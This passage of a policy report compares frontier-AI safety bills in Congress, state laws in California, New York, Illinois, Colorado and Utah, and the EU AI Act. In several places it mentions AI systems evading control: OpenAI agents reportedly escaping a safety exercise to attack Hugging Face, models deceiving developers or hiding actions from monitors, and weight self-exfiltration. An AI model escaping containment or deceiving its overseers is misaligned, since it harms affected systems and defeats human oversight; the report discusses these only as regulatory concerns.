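The same section would also limit all federal officials, including the president, by becoming their only way to restrict a frontier model on the ground of imminent catastrophe. Trump's administration has preferred to improvise, as it did with export controls on Anthropic's models. If Obernolte and Trahan's bill were law, a developer could ask a court to block an improvised restriction imposed on that ground.

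Obernolte said Congress must ensure that the regulatory framework "keeps pace" (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*). Even if Trump had signed the bill on the day it was introduced, officials would have had until 19 January 2027 to write minimum requirements for companies' frameworks, and companies would have had until 23 July 2027 to publish those frameworks. The largest developers would not have needed a verification organisation until a year after officials licensed one, so probably not before 2028. The emergency power would have applied immediately, because it does not depend on new rules.

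### The preemption clause and Trahan's rewrite

The July bill would bar states from adopting or enforcing laws that impose "new substantive obligations" on AI developers concerning outside audits, incident reports or disclosure about catastrophic risk. States could still regulate how people use AI, protect children from it and apply general laws such as consumer protection laws. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office (2026) names the laws the sponsors had in mind: California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315.

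The bill's preemption clause is much narrower than the June draft's, which covered any law specifically on model development. But it has no end date, whereas the draft's would have expired after three years. It would also take effect as soon as the president signed the bill. On the sponsors' reading, California could then no longer enforce its requirement to publish a safety framework, but the federal requirement would not begin for another year.

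The part on incident reports covers safety incidents involving any AI model, but developers would have to report to the federal government only those involving frontier models. A state could therefore lose the power to require reports from a smaller developer, even though the federal government would not require them either.

Trahan changed course after the November election. On 19 November she released an outline of a new version with "floor preemption", which sets a federal minimum and lets stricter state laws stand. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the new version would also expand incident reporting and require disclosures and audits of recursive self-improvement. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, and Trahan was considering going ahead without him. She had not released the full text by the end of November.

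The rewrite answers Carson's and Bullock's main objection and closes the gaps above in states with stricter laws. But a company would still have to follow California's law if it was stricter than the federal one, so the trade association and its allies would gain much less from supporting the bill. Republicans who backed it to get one national standard would also have less reason to vote for it.

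### A kill switch and a ban

Two other bills take different approaches. Ted Lieu and the Republican Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on the same day as the FRONTIER Act. Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 3 September and introduced it about three weeks later. Some early coverage treated the bill as already introduced, but the 3 September release from Sanders's office, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, called it "forthcoming".

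| | FRONTIER Act | AI Kill Switch Act | Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it covers | General models trained with more than 10^26 operations | Systems developed with computing power worth more than $100 million, from companies that earn at least $500 million a year from them | Systems that match or exceed people across a broad range of tasks, or could disempower humanity |
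| Main duty | Publish frameworks, accept audits, report incidents within 72 hours | Keep the ability to shut the system down, report incidents within 15 days | Do not build or deploy superintelligence; pause other advanced development until a regulator has rules |
| Enforcer | Commerce Department, with federal and state attorneys general | Department of Homeland Security, through its cybersecurity agency | A new cabinet-level agency |
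| Heaviest penalty | $10 million a day, or ten years in prison, for defying an emergency order | $20 million a day for defying an order | 20 years in prison, and a "corporate death penalty" for companies |

Moran called the kill switch "achievable policy" in a statement printed in PYMNTS's *House Bill Seeks DHS Authority to Throttle Rogue AI Systems*. It looks easier to pass than a ban, since most companies would say they can already turn off their own models. Lieu argued that AI systems can "resist human intervention", according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need kill switch under new bipartisan bill* (2026).

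Rep. Ted Lieu's bill would do less than its name suggests. His office's press release, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), describes a power to shut down a system that "can cause catastrophic harm". But under the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), the Secretary of Homeland Security could order a shutdown only after determining that a "covered incident" had already occurred. The threshold for an incident is fairly low, since a system that hid its actions from a monitoring mechanism would qualify even if it harmed nobody. The FRONTIER Act, by contrast, would let the Commerce Secretary act before anything had gone wrong.

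Two of the bill's exclusions matter more. It covers a company only if the company offers the system to outside customers, so it might not apply to models that developers keep for internal use, a practice that worried Britain's AI Security Institute. The bill also excludes incidents during "structured testing". The attack on Hugging Face began during a safety exercise, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). Under the bill, OpenAI could have argued that the attack was part of a test, and the government could have replied that a test ends once the agents get out.

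The printed text is dated 13 July, which may explain this. Its drafters had probably finished most of it before OpenAI disclosed what its agents had done, although Politico tied the bill to the hack in *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026), which Lieu's office republished. Homeland Security could fix the gap for internal models, because the bill requires it to update the definitions of covered companies and systems within 90 days, but it would not have the same power to change the definition of an incident.

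The superintelligence ban depends even more heavily on a definition. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's summary of their bill, defines superintelligence to include any system that can match human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that someone could easily modify to do so. A strict regulator might decide that models already on sale meet that test. Crowell & Moring's account of the bill lists other criteria, including the ability to speed up AI research and to enter secured systems without permission. OpenAI's agents entered a secured system in July. If meeting one criterion were enough, the ban would cover existing models, and companies would have to withdraw products that millions of people use.

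Supporters might accept that, since they want development to stop before anyone crosses a line that is hard to see. But a cautious member would find the bill much harder to support than its title suggests, because most people would understand "superintelligence" to mean something that does not exist yet.

### Where the bills stopped

None of the three bills had reached a floor vote by early December. Both July bills were introduced shortly before the summer recess in an election year, which left very few working days. On 6 August Lieu said Congress needed to pass his bill "this year", according to his office's *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year* (2026). PolicyRisk's *AI Kill Switch Act* still listed the bill as in committee at the end of August.

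The House sent the FRONTIER Act to the Energy and Commerce Committee and the Science, Space, and Technology Committee because each has authority over part of the bill. Either committee can slow it down, and House leaders may have to reconcile their versions. In March of that year, Sanders had already introduced a bill to pause new data centers until Congress protects the public from AI. The Senate referred it to the Commerce Committee (U.S. Senate, 2026), where it stalled.

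One safety bill did have the support of people who control the agenda. In September, Cruz was negotiating it with the Democrat Amy Klobuchar and John Thune, the Senate majority leader. Cruz could have moved it through his committee, and Thune could have given it time on the floor. LaCasse reported that people familiar with the talks told Semafor that Jacob Coxon's resignation was a large part of the motive, and that this was the only realistic chance of a law before the election. The negotiators expected to introduce the bill within about a week, but Congress had passed nothing by the election. This suggests that such support is not enough when negotiators start two months before an election and still have to agree on the text.

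Members can sometimes bypass the committees by attaching a proposal to a bill that has to pass. Senators Adam Schiff, a Democrat, and Jim Banks, a Republican, filed an amendment on AI security to the annual defence bill. The Congressional Record shows it was "ordered to lie on the table", meaning it was available for a vote but nobody had called one.

Restrictions on selling AI chips to China have a better chance of passing by the same route. In November, House Speaker Mike Johnson and House Democratic leader Hakeem Jeffries both supported adding them to the defence bill. Lau and colleagues attribute some of the momentum to a scandal over Nvidia's chief executive and a suspected Chinese intelligence asset. Both parties already agree about competition with China, so leaders can move quickly on chips without first settling how dangerous AI is. But the restrictions would not require American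 developers to make their models safer.

### The fight over a select committee

Bill Foster and Ted Lieu want the House to create a select committee on AI with the power to subpoena witnesses and documents. They argue that AI touches so many subjects that no existing committee follows all of it. Foster told Politico that voters in his district raise AI more than almost any other issue, and that Democrats should not repeat the Republicans' mistake of leaving Congress uninvolved.

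The proposed AI panel faces resistance from within the Democratic Party. Lau and colleagues report that some Democrats already sit on committees with authority over AI, and that by November some incoming committee leaders were lobbying against a panel to protect that authority. Jeffries, who is set to become Speaker in January, declined in October to rule one out. In the Senate, Chris Van Hollen backed a joint committee of both chambers, but on 1 December Democrats re-elected Schumer as their leader over Van Hollen. Schumer has not given his view on the proposal.

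The committee leaders' objection has some merit, though they have an obvious interest in keeping their power. House select committees usually investigate and recommend, while the permanent committees keep control of bills. Unless the House gave the new panel authority over legislation, the FRONTIER Act would still have to pass the same two committees. A panel could inform members better and expose what companies know, which would shorten the recognition lag. It would do much less to shorten the decision lag, and might lengthen it if leaders waited for the panel's findings.

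A smaller body, the AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, already exists. Members of both parties founded it in November, and its co-chairs are Moran and the Democrats Don Beyer and George Whitesides. More than two dozen members have joined. They plan to help write bills and to investigate why AI systems malfunction, using their contacts in industry and the intelligence agencies. A caucus is a voluntary group without subpoena power, so a company can decline to answer its questions.

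### The election and divided government

Democrats won both chambers in November 2026, with at least 259 seats to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate, according to Lau and colleagues. They will choose the Speaker, the committee chairs and most of what reaches the floor. Because many voters are thinking about AI and data centers, members who spent 2026 waiting for a hearing on their AI safety bills can expect a better reception.

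Democrats still need Republican votes to pass AI safety bills. Opponents in the Senate can block most bills unless 60 senators vote to end debate, and Democrats are four short of that. If Trump vetoed a bill, supporters would need two-thirds of each chamber to override him, which means every Democrat plus 11 Republican senators and about 31 House Republicans. Trump has asked for a light national standard and might sign a bill that offered one. He seems less likely to sign a bill like Trahan's current proposal, which would let California go further.

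Congress can still find large majorities on AI when the issue affects voters directly. On 9 November the Senate voted 73 to 25 to advance a bill on federal permits that includes protections for people whose electricity bills rise because of data centers. It is harder to win that many votes for legislation on a danger that many senators consider speculative than for legislation on data centers and electricity bills, which voters can see for themselves.

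### Starting again in January

In his Senate speech on 2 December, Sanders compared AI with other products, pointing out that a health department will shut a restaurant that makes its customers sick, according to Common Dreams (2026). He also said incidents such as the recent disruptions to air travel, banking and email could be the start of "catastrophic breakdowns" in critical infrastructure.

Congress has not given any federal official a power designed for shutting down a frontier model, and the restaurant comparison is a good argument for creating one. But inspectors usually close a restaurant after someone has found a problem, and they know what a safe kitchen looks like. Sanders wants a ban because he fears that neither will be true of superintelligence.

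Lieu and Trahan, like Sanders, will have to reintroduce their bills in January, with new numbers, cosponsor lists and committee referrals. The FRONTIER Act had 11 cosponsors by mid-November, and Trahan may keep fewer of its Republican cosponsors if Obernolte doesn't back it.

They will also have more competition. Ro Khanna, a cosponsor of the Sanders–Casar ban, is preparing a bill to prohibit models capable of recursive self-improvement until federal safeguards are in place. Senator-elect Abdul El-Sayed of Michigan wants to ban superintelligence and recursive self-improvement. Scott Wiener, who wrote several of California's AI laws as a state senator, is joining the House with proposals for independently verified safety standards and protection for whistleblowers.

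## Frontier AI laws in the American states

Three states have written safety duties for frontier developers into law, which Congress has not done. Scott Wiener, who will enter Congress, wrote California's law, SB 53, which was enacted in September 2025. New York followed in December 2025 and Illinois in July 2026. All three laws require less of developers than Wiener's original 2024 bill, and in California and New York most of the cuts came after the governor objected.

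Bills were easier to pass in these states than in Congress. Democrats held the governorship and both chambers in all three, and none of the state senates needs a 60% vote to end debate. California had an extra reason to act, since 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies are based there, according to the California Governor's Office's *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024). A California law therefore reaches most of the companies that Congress is still arguing about. The state bills also reached the governor's desk, and in California and New York the threat of a veto largely determined their contents.

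### California's first attempt

Wiener introduced SB 1047 on 7 February 2024, according to AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)*. It covered models that took more than 10^26 computing operations and more than $100 million to train. The bill would have required developers to write a safety protocol and build in a way to shut the model down before training it, and to assess its risks and add safeguards before releasing it.

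The strongest provision of the California Legislature's *SB 1047* would have barred a developer from releasing a model if there was an "unreasonable risk" that it would cause or materially enable a critical harm, such as mass casualties from a biological weapon. Courts use similar tests in negligence cases, but usually after an accident and with some record of how such accidents happen. No such record exists for AI catastrophes, so developers would have had to guess what a court would later consider reasonable. Inside Global Tech explains that a new nine-member Board of Frontier Models would have approved state guidance on unreasonable risk.

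The dispute over SB 1047 did not follow party lines. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action campaigned for the bill and responded to its veto in *Governor Newsom Vetoes AI Safety Bill SB 1047, Disappointing Advocates* (2024). Yoshua Bengio and Elon Musk also supported it. Anthropic asked for amendments, got several, and then wrote that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it, as did Nancy Pelosi and several other California Democrats in Congress. Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist, argued that it would harm academic research, as well as developers who release their models openly, since those developers cannot control how others use the models.

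Both chambers passed the bill by large majorities, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. He gave three main reasons:

- **The bill targeted the wrong models.** It applied only to the largest and most expensive ones, although smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. It could therefore give the public a "false sense of security", in words quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024).
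- **It ignored how people use a model.** The same strict standards would apply to a large system whether it did something trivial or helped to run a power grid.
- **It lacked evidence.** Newsom wanted rules based on a study of what AI systems can do, though he agreed that California should not wait for a catastrophe.

Zvi Mowshowitz replied in *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047* that the bill mostly required companies to have a safety policy, disclose it and follow it. That fairly describes much of the text but understates the prohibition on release.

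Newsom's first reason is hard to reconcile with the law he signed a year later, which uses the same threshold of 10^26 operations and puts most of its duties only on companies with annual revenue above $500 million. The two measures differ far more in how much they require than in which models they cover, so the requirements were probably his real concern.

### The expert report and SB 53

When Newsom vetoed SB 1047, he asked a group of experts, including Li, to advise on rules for frontier models. Their final report, in June 2025, emphasised transparency and reporting. MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* suggests that the report "perhaps gave the green light" to Wiener, who rewrote another of his bills, SB 53, along the same lines the following month. Newsom would have found it awkward to veto a bill based on advice he had commissioned.

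Newsom signed SB 53 exactly one year after the veto. The table compares it with the vetoed bill, using the chaptered text in GovBuddy's *SB 53*.

| Duty | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 (in force) |
|---|---|---|
| Safety plan | Write one before training and give it to the attorney general | Publish one and follow it |
| Dangerous models | Do not release a model that poses an unreasonable risk of critical harm | No prohibition |
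| Shutdown | Be able to turn the model off | No duty |
| Outside audit | Every year from 2026 | No duty, but describe any use of outside assessors |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger |
| Internal use | Do not use a model that poses an unreasonable risk, except to train or test it | Send the state summaries of risk assessments, normally every three months |
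| Whistleblowers | Do not retaliate | Do not retaliate |
| Computing suppliers | Adopt safeguards of their own | No duty |
| Oversight | A new Board of Frontier Models | Existing state offices |

SB 53 allows the state to fine a large developer that breaks its own published framework or makes a materially misleading statement about catastrophic risk. The state can also use the reports on internal use to learn about models that the public has not yet seen.

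But each company writes the framework it has to follow, and can weaken it later as long as it publishes the new version with a justification within 30 days. Only the attorney general can sue, and the maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which is 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company that has to publish a framework.

California's SB 53 requires companies to report critical safety incidents, but loss of control counts as one only if it causes death or bodily injury. The FRONTIER Act in Congress would count it even if nobody was hurt. SB 53 was already in force when Hugging Face was attacked. The attack apparently injured nobody, so OpenAI's clearest reason to report it would have been the clause on models that deceive their developer to get round its controls. That clause applies only if the behaviour shows a materially greater catastrophic risk and did not occur in a test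 designed to provoke it. California lawmakers could reasonably want to spare companies from reporting every odd result, but they gave up some of the early warnings that would be most useful if the first serious loss of control might be irreversible.

### New York's RAISE Act

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025, while Wiener was still waiting for Newsom's experts to report. The version it passed was closer to SB 1047 than to SB 53. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on 19 December on condition that legislators amend it, as Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) explains. She signed the amended version on 27 March 2026.

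| | Passed in June 2025 | Final text, March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Companies with the main duties | Those that spend more than $100 million on computing for frontier models | Frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million |
| Release of dangerous models | Banned if the risk of critical harm is unreasonable | No ban |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 72 hours |
| Highest penalty | $10 million, then $30 million for repeat violations | $1 million, then $3 million |
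| Detailed rules | Left largely to the statute | New York Department of Financial Services can write them |

Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* points out that the revenue threshold is identical to California's. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) quotes the memorandum in which Hochul complained that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity". That was a fair criticism of the ban on unreasonable risk, but it doesn't explain the lower penalties, because a $30 million fine is as specific as a $3 million one. The wish to match California explains them better, and matching benefits companies because they can prepare much the same documents for both states.

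New York's law still goes further than California's in two respects. Its deadline for incident reports is shorter, and the state's financial regulator has broad powers to write and enforce rules, so officials can add detail without another bill.

### Illinois adds an audit

Illinois then adopted the common text and restored one of the duties Newsom had rejected. SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, requires developers with revenue above $500 million to hire an independent auditor every year. The House passed it 110 to 0 and the Senate 52 to 5, according to anintent, citing NBC News. Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July 2026.

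Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* calls the Illinois audit a significant obligation with no equivalent in the California or New York laws. The audit checks compliance, so it can catch a company that publishes a strict framework and ignores it. California and New York have no routine way to detect this. Like the yearly audit in the FRONTIER Act, the Illinois audit does not assess whether the framework itself is good.

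Most of the Illinois law takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the audit duty begins on 1 January 2028. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the extra year as time for developers to work out how to combine the audit with what they already do to comply with California and New York law. Auditors need the time too, because frontier AI auditing is a new profession with few agreed methods.

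OpenAI and Anthropic both backed the Illinois bill. OpenAI had opposed SB 1047, which, like the Illinois bill, required yearly audits, so it had either changed its view of regulation or objected mainly to SB 1047's other requirements. Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei's position has moved further. In a June 2026 essay, quoted in the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee's *SB 813* (2026), he said it was time to "go beyond transparency" and let the government block models that fail safety tests, a power Illinois's law doesn't grant.

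### California's laws on auditors

On 9 September 2026 Newsom signed two more bills. California promoted them as strengthening independent checks on AI, but neither requires developers to have their models checked.

SB 813 requires the Government Operations Agency to decide by 1 January 2028 how an auditor can qualify as an "independent verification organization". The agency must consider auditors' expertise and independence from the companies they assess. But the chaptered text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* expressly states that the law does not require AI developers or operators to hire such an organisation. The Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney's *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks* also calls the framework voluntary.

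CalMatters' *SB 813* shows that an early version of the bill gave developers an incentive to seek certification. If an approved private body had certified a model that then injured someone, a court would have presumed that the developer had taken reasonable care unless the injured person proved otherwise. Legislators dropped that protection, and later a seven-member commission that would have written safety standards for auditors to apply. In the final version, an audit is relevant evidence in a lawsuit but does not settle it. This is fairer to injured people but gives developers less reason to volunteer for an audit.

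AB 1405 regulates AI auditors. It requires the state to open a public registry by 1 January 2029, according to the digest in CalMatters' *AB 1405*. From that date, nobody can sell or carry out a covered AI audit in California without registering, and registered auditors must follow rules on conflicts of interest. Citizen Portal reports that the California Chamber of Commerce called an earlier version premature because the field had no objective standards for judging auditors. The objection has some merit, since a registry can make a poor auditor look official. SB 813's criteria might help if they are good and are ready before the registry opens.

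McNerney, who sponsored SB 813, said California was acting because Washington was "unable or unwilling" to, and referred to threats that "just this week we learned" about. Newsom signed the bill the day after Coxon resigned, but the legislature had finished its work on it on 30 August, so Coxon's warning did not lead to the law.

### Colorado's AI Act never took effect

Colorado acted before any of these states and passed a much broader law. Governor Jared Polis signed its AI Act on 17 May 2024, though he said he had reservations. The act dealt with discrimination rather than catastrophe. According to Alston & Bird's summary, it covered companies that built or used "high-risk" systems to make important decisions about jobs, schooling, loans, healthcare, housing or insurance.

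Colorado's AI law was due to take effect in February 2026. In 2025 legislators tried and failed to amend its substance, and instead postponed it to 30 June 2026. Musk's company xAI challenged the law in court, and a federal court temporarily blocked its enforcement on 27 April (Scace, 2026, *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law*). On 14 May Governor Polis signed a replacement, SB 26-189. The original act never took effect (Morrison Foerster, 2026).

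Colorado's replacement AI law drops the concept of algorithmic discrimination. Companies will instead have to document automated tools, notify consumers and respect certain consumer rights when a tool "materially influences" an important decision. The law applies from 1 January 2027, although Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) warns that xAI's lawsuit could delay it. It requires less of each company than the old law did, but it removes an exemption for small businesses.

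Colorado's experience shows how a long implementation lag can help a law's opponents. For two years they could cite the act's expected costs, while its supporters could not point to anyone it had helped because it had not taken effect. Taft's *Colorado Act Legislation* reports that many in the technology industry warned that companies would avoid doing business in the state. The law's breadth also drew many opponents, because any employer or lender using such software might have to comply. A frontier law affects only a few very large companies, some of which already do much of what it requires. That makes repeal less likely in New York and Illinois, even though the main duties in their laws also start long after signature.

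### The Utah bill and the White House

Utah Republican Doug Fiefia introduced HB 286, a frontier safety bill, on 19 January 2026. The bill, the Utah Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Transparency Amendments* (2026), would have required developers to publish safety and child-protection plans and summaries of their risk assessments, and protected whistleblowers. It was about as demanding as California's law.

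The White House's *Opposition to Utah HB 286* (2026) is a single sentence, dated 12 February, that calls the bill "unfixable". It suggests no amendment and doesn't identify which of the bill's duties the White House objected to. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the administration was also pressing Fiefia to abandon the bill.

Fiefia nevertheless argued for HB 286 on the House floor, telling members about a teenager who, he said, had used a chatbot to learn how to end his life. The Republican majority leader, Casey Snider, then moved to "circle" the bill, which sets it aside. It never got a final vote, according to Utah Public Radio (2026). Its sponsor did not formally withdraw it, though people often describe it as withdrawn. The memo may not have caused the bill's failure, since Utah's leaders may have had their own doubts. Still, the episode suggests why frontier laws have so far passed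 only in states run by Democrats. A president cannot veto state bills but has much more influence over legislators from the president's own party.

### The dates, and where to start counting

| Bill | Introduced | Final passage | Signed | In effect | Earliest enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 1047 | 7 Feb 2024 | 29 Aug 2024 | Vetoed 29 Sept 2024 | Never | Never |
| California SB 53 | 7 Jan 2025; rewritten July 2025 | 13 Sept 2025 | 29 Sept 2025 | 1 Jan 2026 | 1 Jan 2026 |
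| New York RAISE Act | 5 March 2025; amendments 8 Jan 2026 | June 2025; amendments 11 March 2026 | 19 Dec 2025; amendments 27 March 2026 | 1 Jan 2027 | 1 Jan 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | By May 2026 | 27 May 2026 | 6 July 2026 | 1 Jan 2027 | 1 Jan 2027; audits from 1 Jan 2028 |
| California SB 813 | Feb 2025 | 30 Aug 2026 | 9 Sept 2026 | 1 Jan 2027 | No audit duty to enforce |
| California AB 1405 | 21 Feb 2025 | Aug 2026 | 9 Sept 2026 | 1 Jan 2027 | 1 Jan 2029, against unregistered auditors |
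| Colorado AI Act | 10 April 2024 | 8 May 2024 | 17 May 2024 | Never | Never |
| Colorado SB 26-189 | 2026 session | 12 May 2026 | 14 May 2026 | 1 Jan 2027 | 1 Jan 2027, unless a court delays it |
| Utah HB 286 | 19 Jan 2026 | Never | Never | Never | Never |

The last column gives the first date on which a state could enforce the law, which may be well before it brings a case.

Late rewrites make some of the introduction dates misleading. FastDemocracy's *Artificial intelligence models* shows that when California's Senate first passed SB 53 on 28 May 2025, the bill dealt with whistleblowers and a public computing cluster. February 2024 is the fairest start for measuring how long California took to go from a proposal on frontier safety to a law, because legislators spent most of that year debating the subject. Counting from the July rewrite leaves out that debate and makes California look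 very quick.

For New York, the introduction date is a fair starting point, but the first signature is a poor end point because the version Hochul signed in December was never meant to take effect unchanged. For SB 813, the introduction date is misleading. The commission was still in the bill on 1 July 2026, and legislators removed it before the final vote on 30 August, so the enacted text was much newer than the bill number suggests.

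### The objection to fifty sets of rules

The main argument for federal preemption, made by technology companies and the Trump administration, is that a developer selling the same model nationwide would have to follow every state's rules, so the strictest state would in effect regulate the rest of the country. In his December 2025 order, Trump complained of "50 discordant" standards, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025).

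The states reply that they are filling a gap in federal law, and they have tried to do so with similar laws. When he signed SB 53, Newsom said California could shape policy elsewhere "especially in the absence of a comprehensive federal framework", according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. New York rewrote its law to match California's, and Illinois borrowed from both. Lawmakers estimate that the three states account for about 40% of the American AI market, Dougherty (2026) reports. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026) describes the three laws together as "essentially a national framework".

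For frontier developers, the states currently have the stronger case. The laws differ, but a company can generally satisfy all three by meeting the strictest version of each duty, and most of the duties apply only to the largest companies. California officials can also accept compliance with an equivalent federal standard for incident reports in place of the state's own. The objection is stronger for laws like Colorado's, which apply to ordinary businesses that may operate in many states without a large legal department.

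California lawmakers accept part of the industry's argument for uniform rules. SB 53 overrides any city or county rule on frontier developers' catastrophic risks adopted since the start of 2025. OpenAI and Anthropic supported the Illinois law and both of California's 2026 laws, and according to MLex (2026) they are still asking Congress for national rules. State laws could also diverge as New York's financial regulator begins to write its own rules, or if another state restores the ban on releasing dangerous models.

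## The EU AI Act from proposal to enforcement

The European Union's AI Act is a single law covering 27 countries, the kind of market-wide law that AI companies are asking Congress to pass. It places binding safety duties on frontier developers. The European Commission proposed the Act in April 2021, nineteen months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so legislators had to add the rules for the most capable models during negotiations.

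### A law about uses of AI

The European Commission knew that the subject would not stand still, and described AI in its proposal as a "fast evolving family of technologies". It hoped to cope with this through what a European Parliament summary calls a "single future-proof definition of AI", and by regulating what people do with AI more than how it works. The proposal sorted uses into four groups:

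- **Banned uses**, such as social scoring by public authorities.
- **High-risk uses**, such as hiring, credit scoring, border control and safety parts in machinery. Providers would have to manage risks, keep records and allow for human oversight.
- **Uses that call for disclosure**, such as chatbots and deepfakes.
- **Everything else**, which would have no new duties.

This approach suits a lot of software, since a face-recognition program can do more harm at a border than on a phone. But it depends on a system's intended purpose, and a general-purpose model doesn't have one. Suppose one company trains a language model and another uses it to build a tool that ranks job applicants. Under the 2021 text, the second company would have had to meet the high-risk duties, although only the first knew how it had trained the model. If nobody had used the model for a listed purpose, neither company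 would have had those duties, however capable the model was.

The speed of the technology only partly explains this gap, because OpenAI had been offering developers access to GPT-3, a general-purpose language model, since 2020. The Commission had modelled its proposal on product-safety law, which assumes that a manufacturer knows what a product is for.

### Before and after ChatGPT

National governments noticed the gap before ChatGPT was released. They negotiate EU laws in the Council of the EU, whose presidency rotates among member states. On 17 May 2022 they discussed a text from the French presidency with a new definition of general-purpose AI systems, according to Agence Europe's *Artificial intelligence, French EU Council Presidency defines requirements for general purpose systems*. The text's examples of such systems included image and speech recognition.

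The Council agreed its position on 6 December 2022, six days after ChatGPT's release and too soon to respond to it. Technology's Legal Edge (2022) explains that the high-risk rules would not apply directly to general-purpose systems. The governments had recognised the problem but left the Commission to decide later how to adapt the rules, in a type of delegated rule called an implementing act.

BusinessEurope, a federation of employers' groups, objected even to this, arguing that broad regulation of general-purpose AI "defies the logic of the risk-based approach". It was right, because nobody can sort a model by its use before knowing what the use will be, but that was also a reason to think the risk-based approach was incomplete.

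The European Parliament was still working on its version when ChatGPT became popular, and adopted it in June 2023 by 499 votes to 28. The Council of the EU later compared that version with its own, in which Article 4b dealt with general-purpose systems that customers might use for high-risk purposes. Parliament's Article 28b set requirements for "foundation models", the large models on which other companies build products. A developer would have had to identify and reduce foreseeable risks before selling one, whatever its customers planned to do with it.

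ChatGPT probably explains much of the difference, but not all of it. Parliament often wants stricter technology laws than national governments do.

### Why France, Germany and Italy resisted

Negotiators from Parliament, the Council and the Commission then had to agree on one text. By October 2023 they were moving towards a tiered system, with light duties for all general-purpose models and stricter ones for the most powerful. In November, France, Germany and Italy objected and proposed "mandatory self-regulation" through codes of conduct. Under this plan, developers would publish information about their models and, at first, face no penalties.

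The three governments argued that the law should regulate uses of AI rather than the underlying technology. Two of them also feared that strict rules would hold back domestic companies, Mistral AI in France and Aleph Alpha in Germany, that were trying to catch up with American developers.

The industrial argument was weaker than it looked. The stricter tier applied to the largest models, and American companies were training most of those. Without enforceable duties on developers, more of the burden would also have fallen on their customers, including many small European businesses that could not inspect the models they used.

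Negotiators reached a deal late on 8 December 2023, after three days of talks. It set two tiers of binding duties for developers of general-purpose models. Developers could show that they were complying by following a code of practice, which kept a role for the codes that France, Germany and Italy had wanted, but the Commission would be able to fine companies that broke the law. Parliament approved the Act in March 2024, and it entered into force on 1 August.

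### What the Act requires and where loss of control appears

All providers of general-purpose models have to keep technical documentation, give information to companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. There are exceptions for some open-source models.

The stricter tier covers models with "systemic risk". The Act defines this as a risk that is specific to the most capable general-purpose models and has a significant impact on the EU market, because of the models' reach or because of harm to health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The harm must also be able to spread at scale through the products that others build on the model. The Act presumes that a model meets the standard if its developer trained it with more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of California's threshold. Under Article 55, the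 provider must also:

1. test the model, including by trying to make it misbehave;
2. assess and reduce systemic risks;
3. record serious incidents and report them to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules;
4. protect the model and its physical infrastructure against cyberattacks.

None of the Act's binding articles mentions loss of control. The risk appears in Recital 110, part of the introductory text that helps courts interpret the law but creates no duties. The recital mentions models that copy themselves or train other models, as well as "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". The Bletchley summit declaration had used that wording a few weeks before the deal on the Act, so the declaration did influence the Act, though in a part that isn't binding.

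The code of practice is more specific. Independent experts drafted it, and the Commission published it on 10 July 2025. Its chapter on safety and security lists loss of control as one of four risks that signatories must always assess. The other three are chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harm; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation.

A signatory has to decide in advance how much of each risk is acceptable, test the model against that standard and report to the AI Office before release. If the risk is too high, the company must reduce it before going ahead. Outside experts normally have to evaluate the model as well. A company has five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, which includes a model copying its own weights to an unauthorized location.

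These commitments go further than California's SB 53, which has no rule against releasing a dangerous model. But companies still propose their own standards of acceptable risk, as they did after the Seoul summit. The code is also voluntary. OpenAI and Anthropic both signed it, according to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*. Meta refused to sign, and xAI signed only the safety chapter. Companies that don't sign must still comply with the Act and prove it another way.

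### A year of duties without enforcement

The Act's duties for general-purpose AI models began to apply on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for another year. *EU Commission counts on scientific advisers to bridge AI models' enforcement gap* (Bertuzzi, 2025) describes the plan for that year. A panel of independent scientists would alert the AI Office to dangerous models, and the office would look into them with its limited powers.

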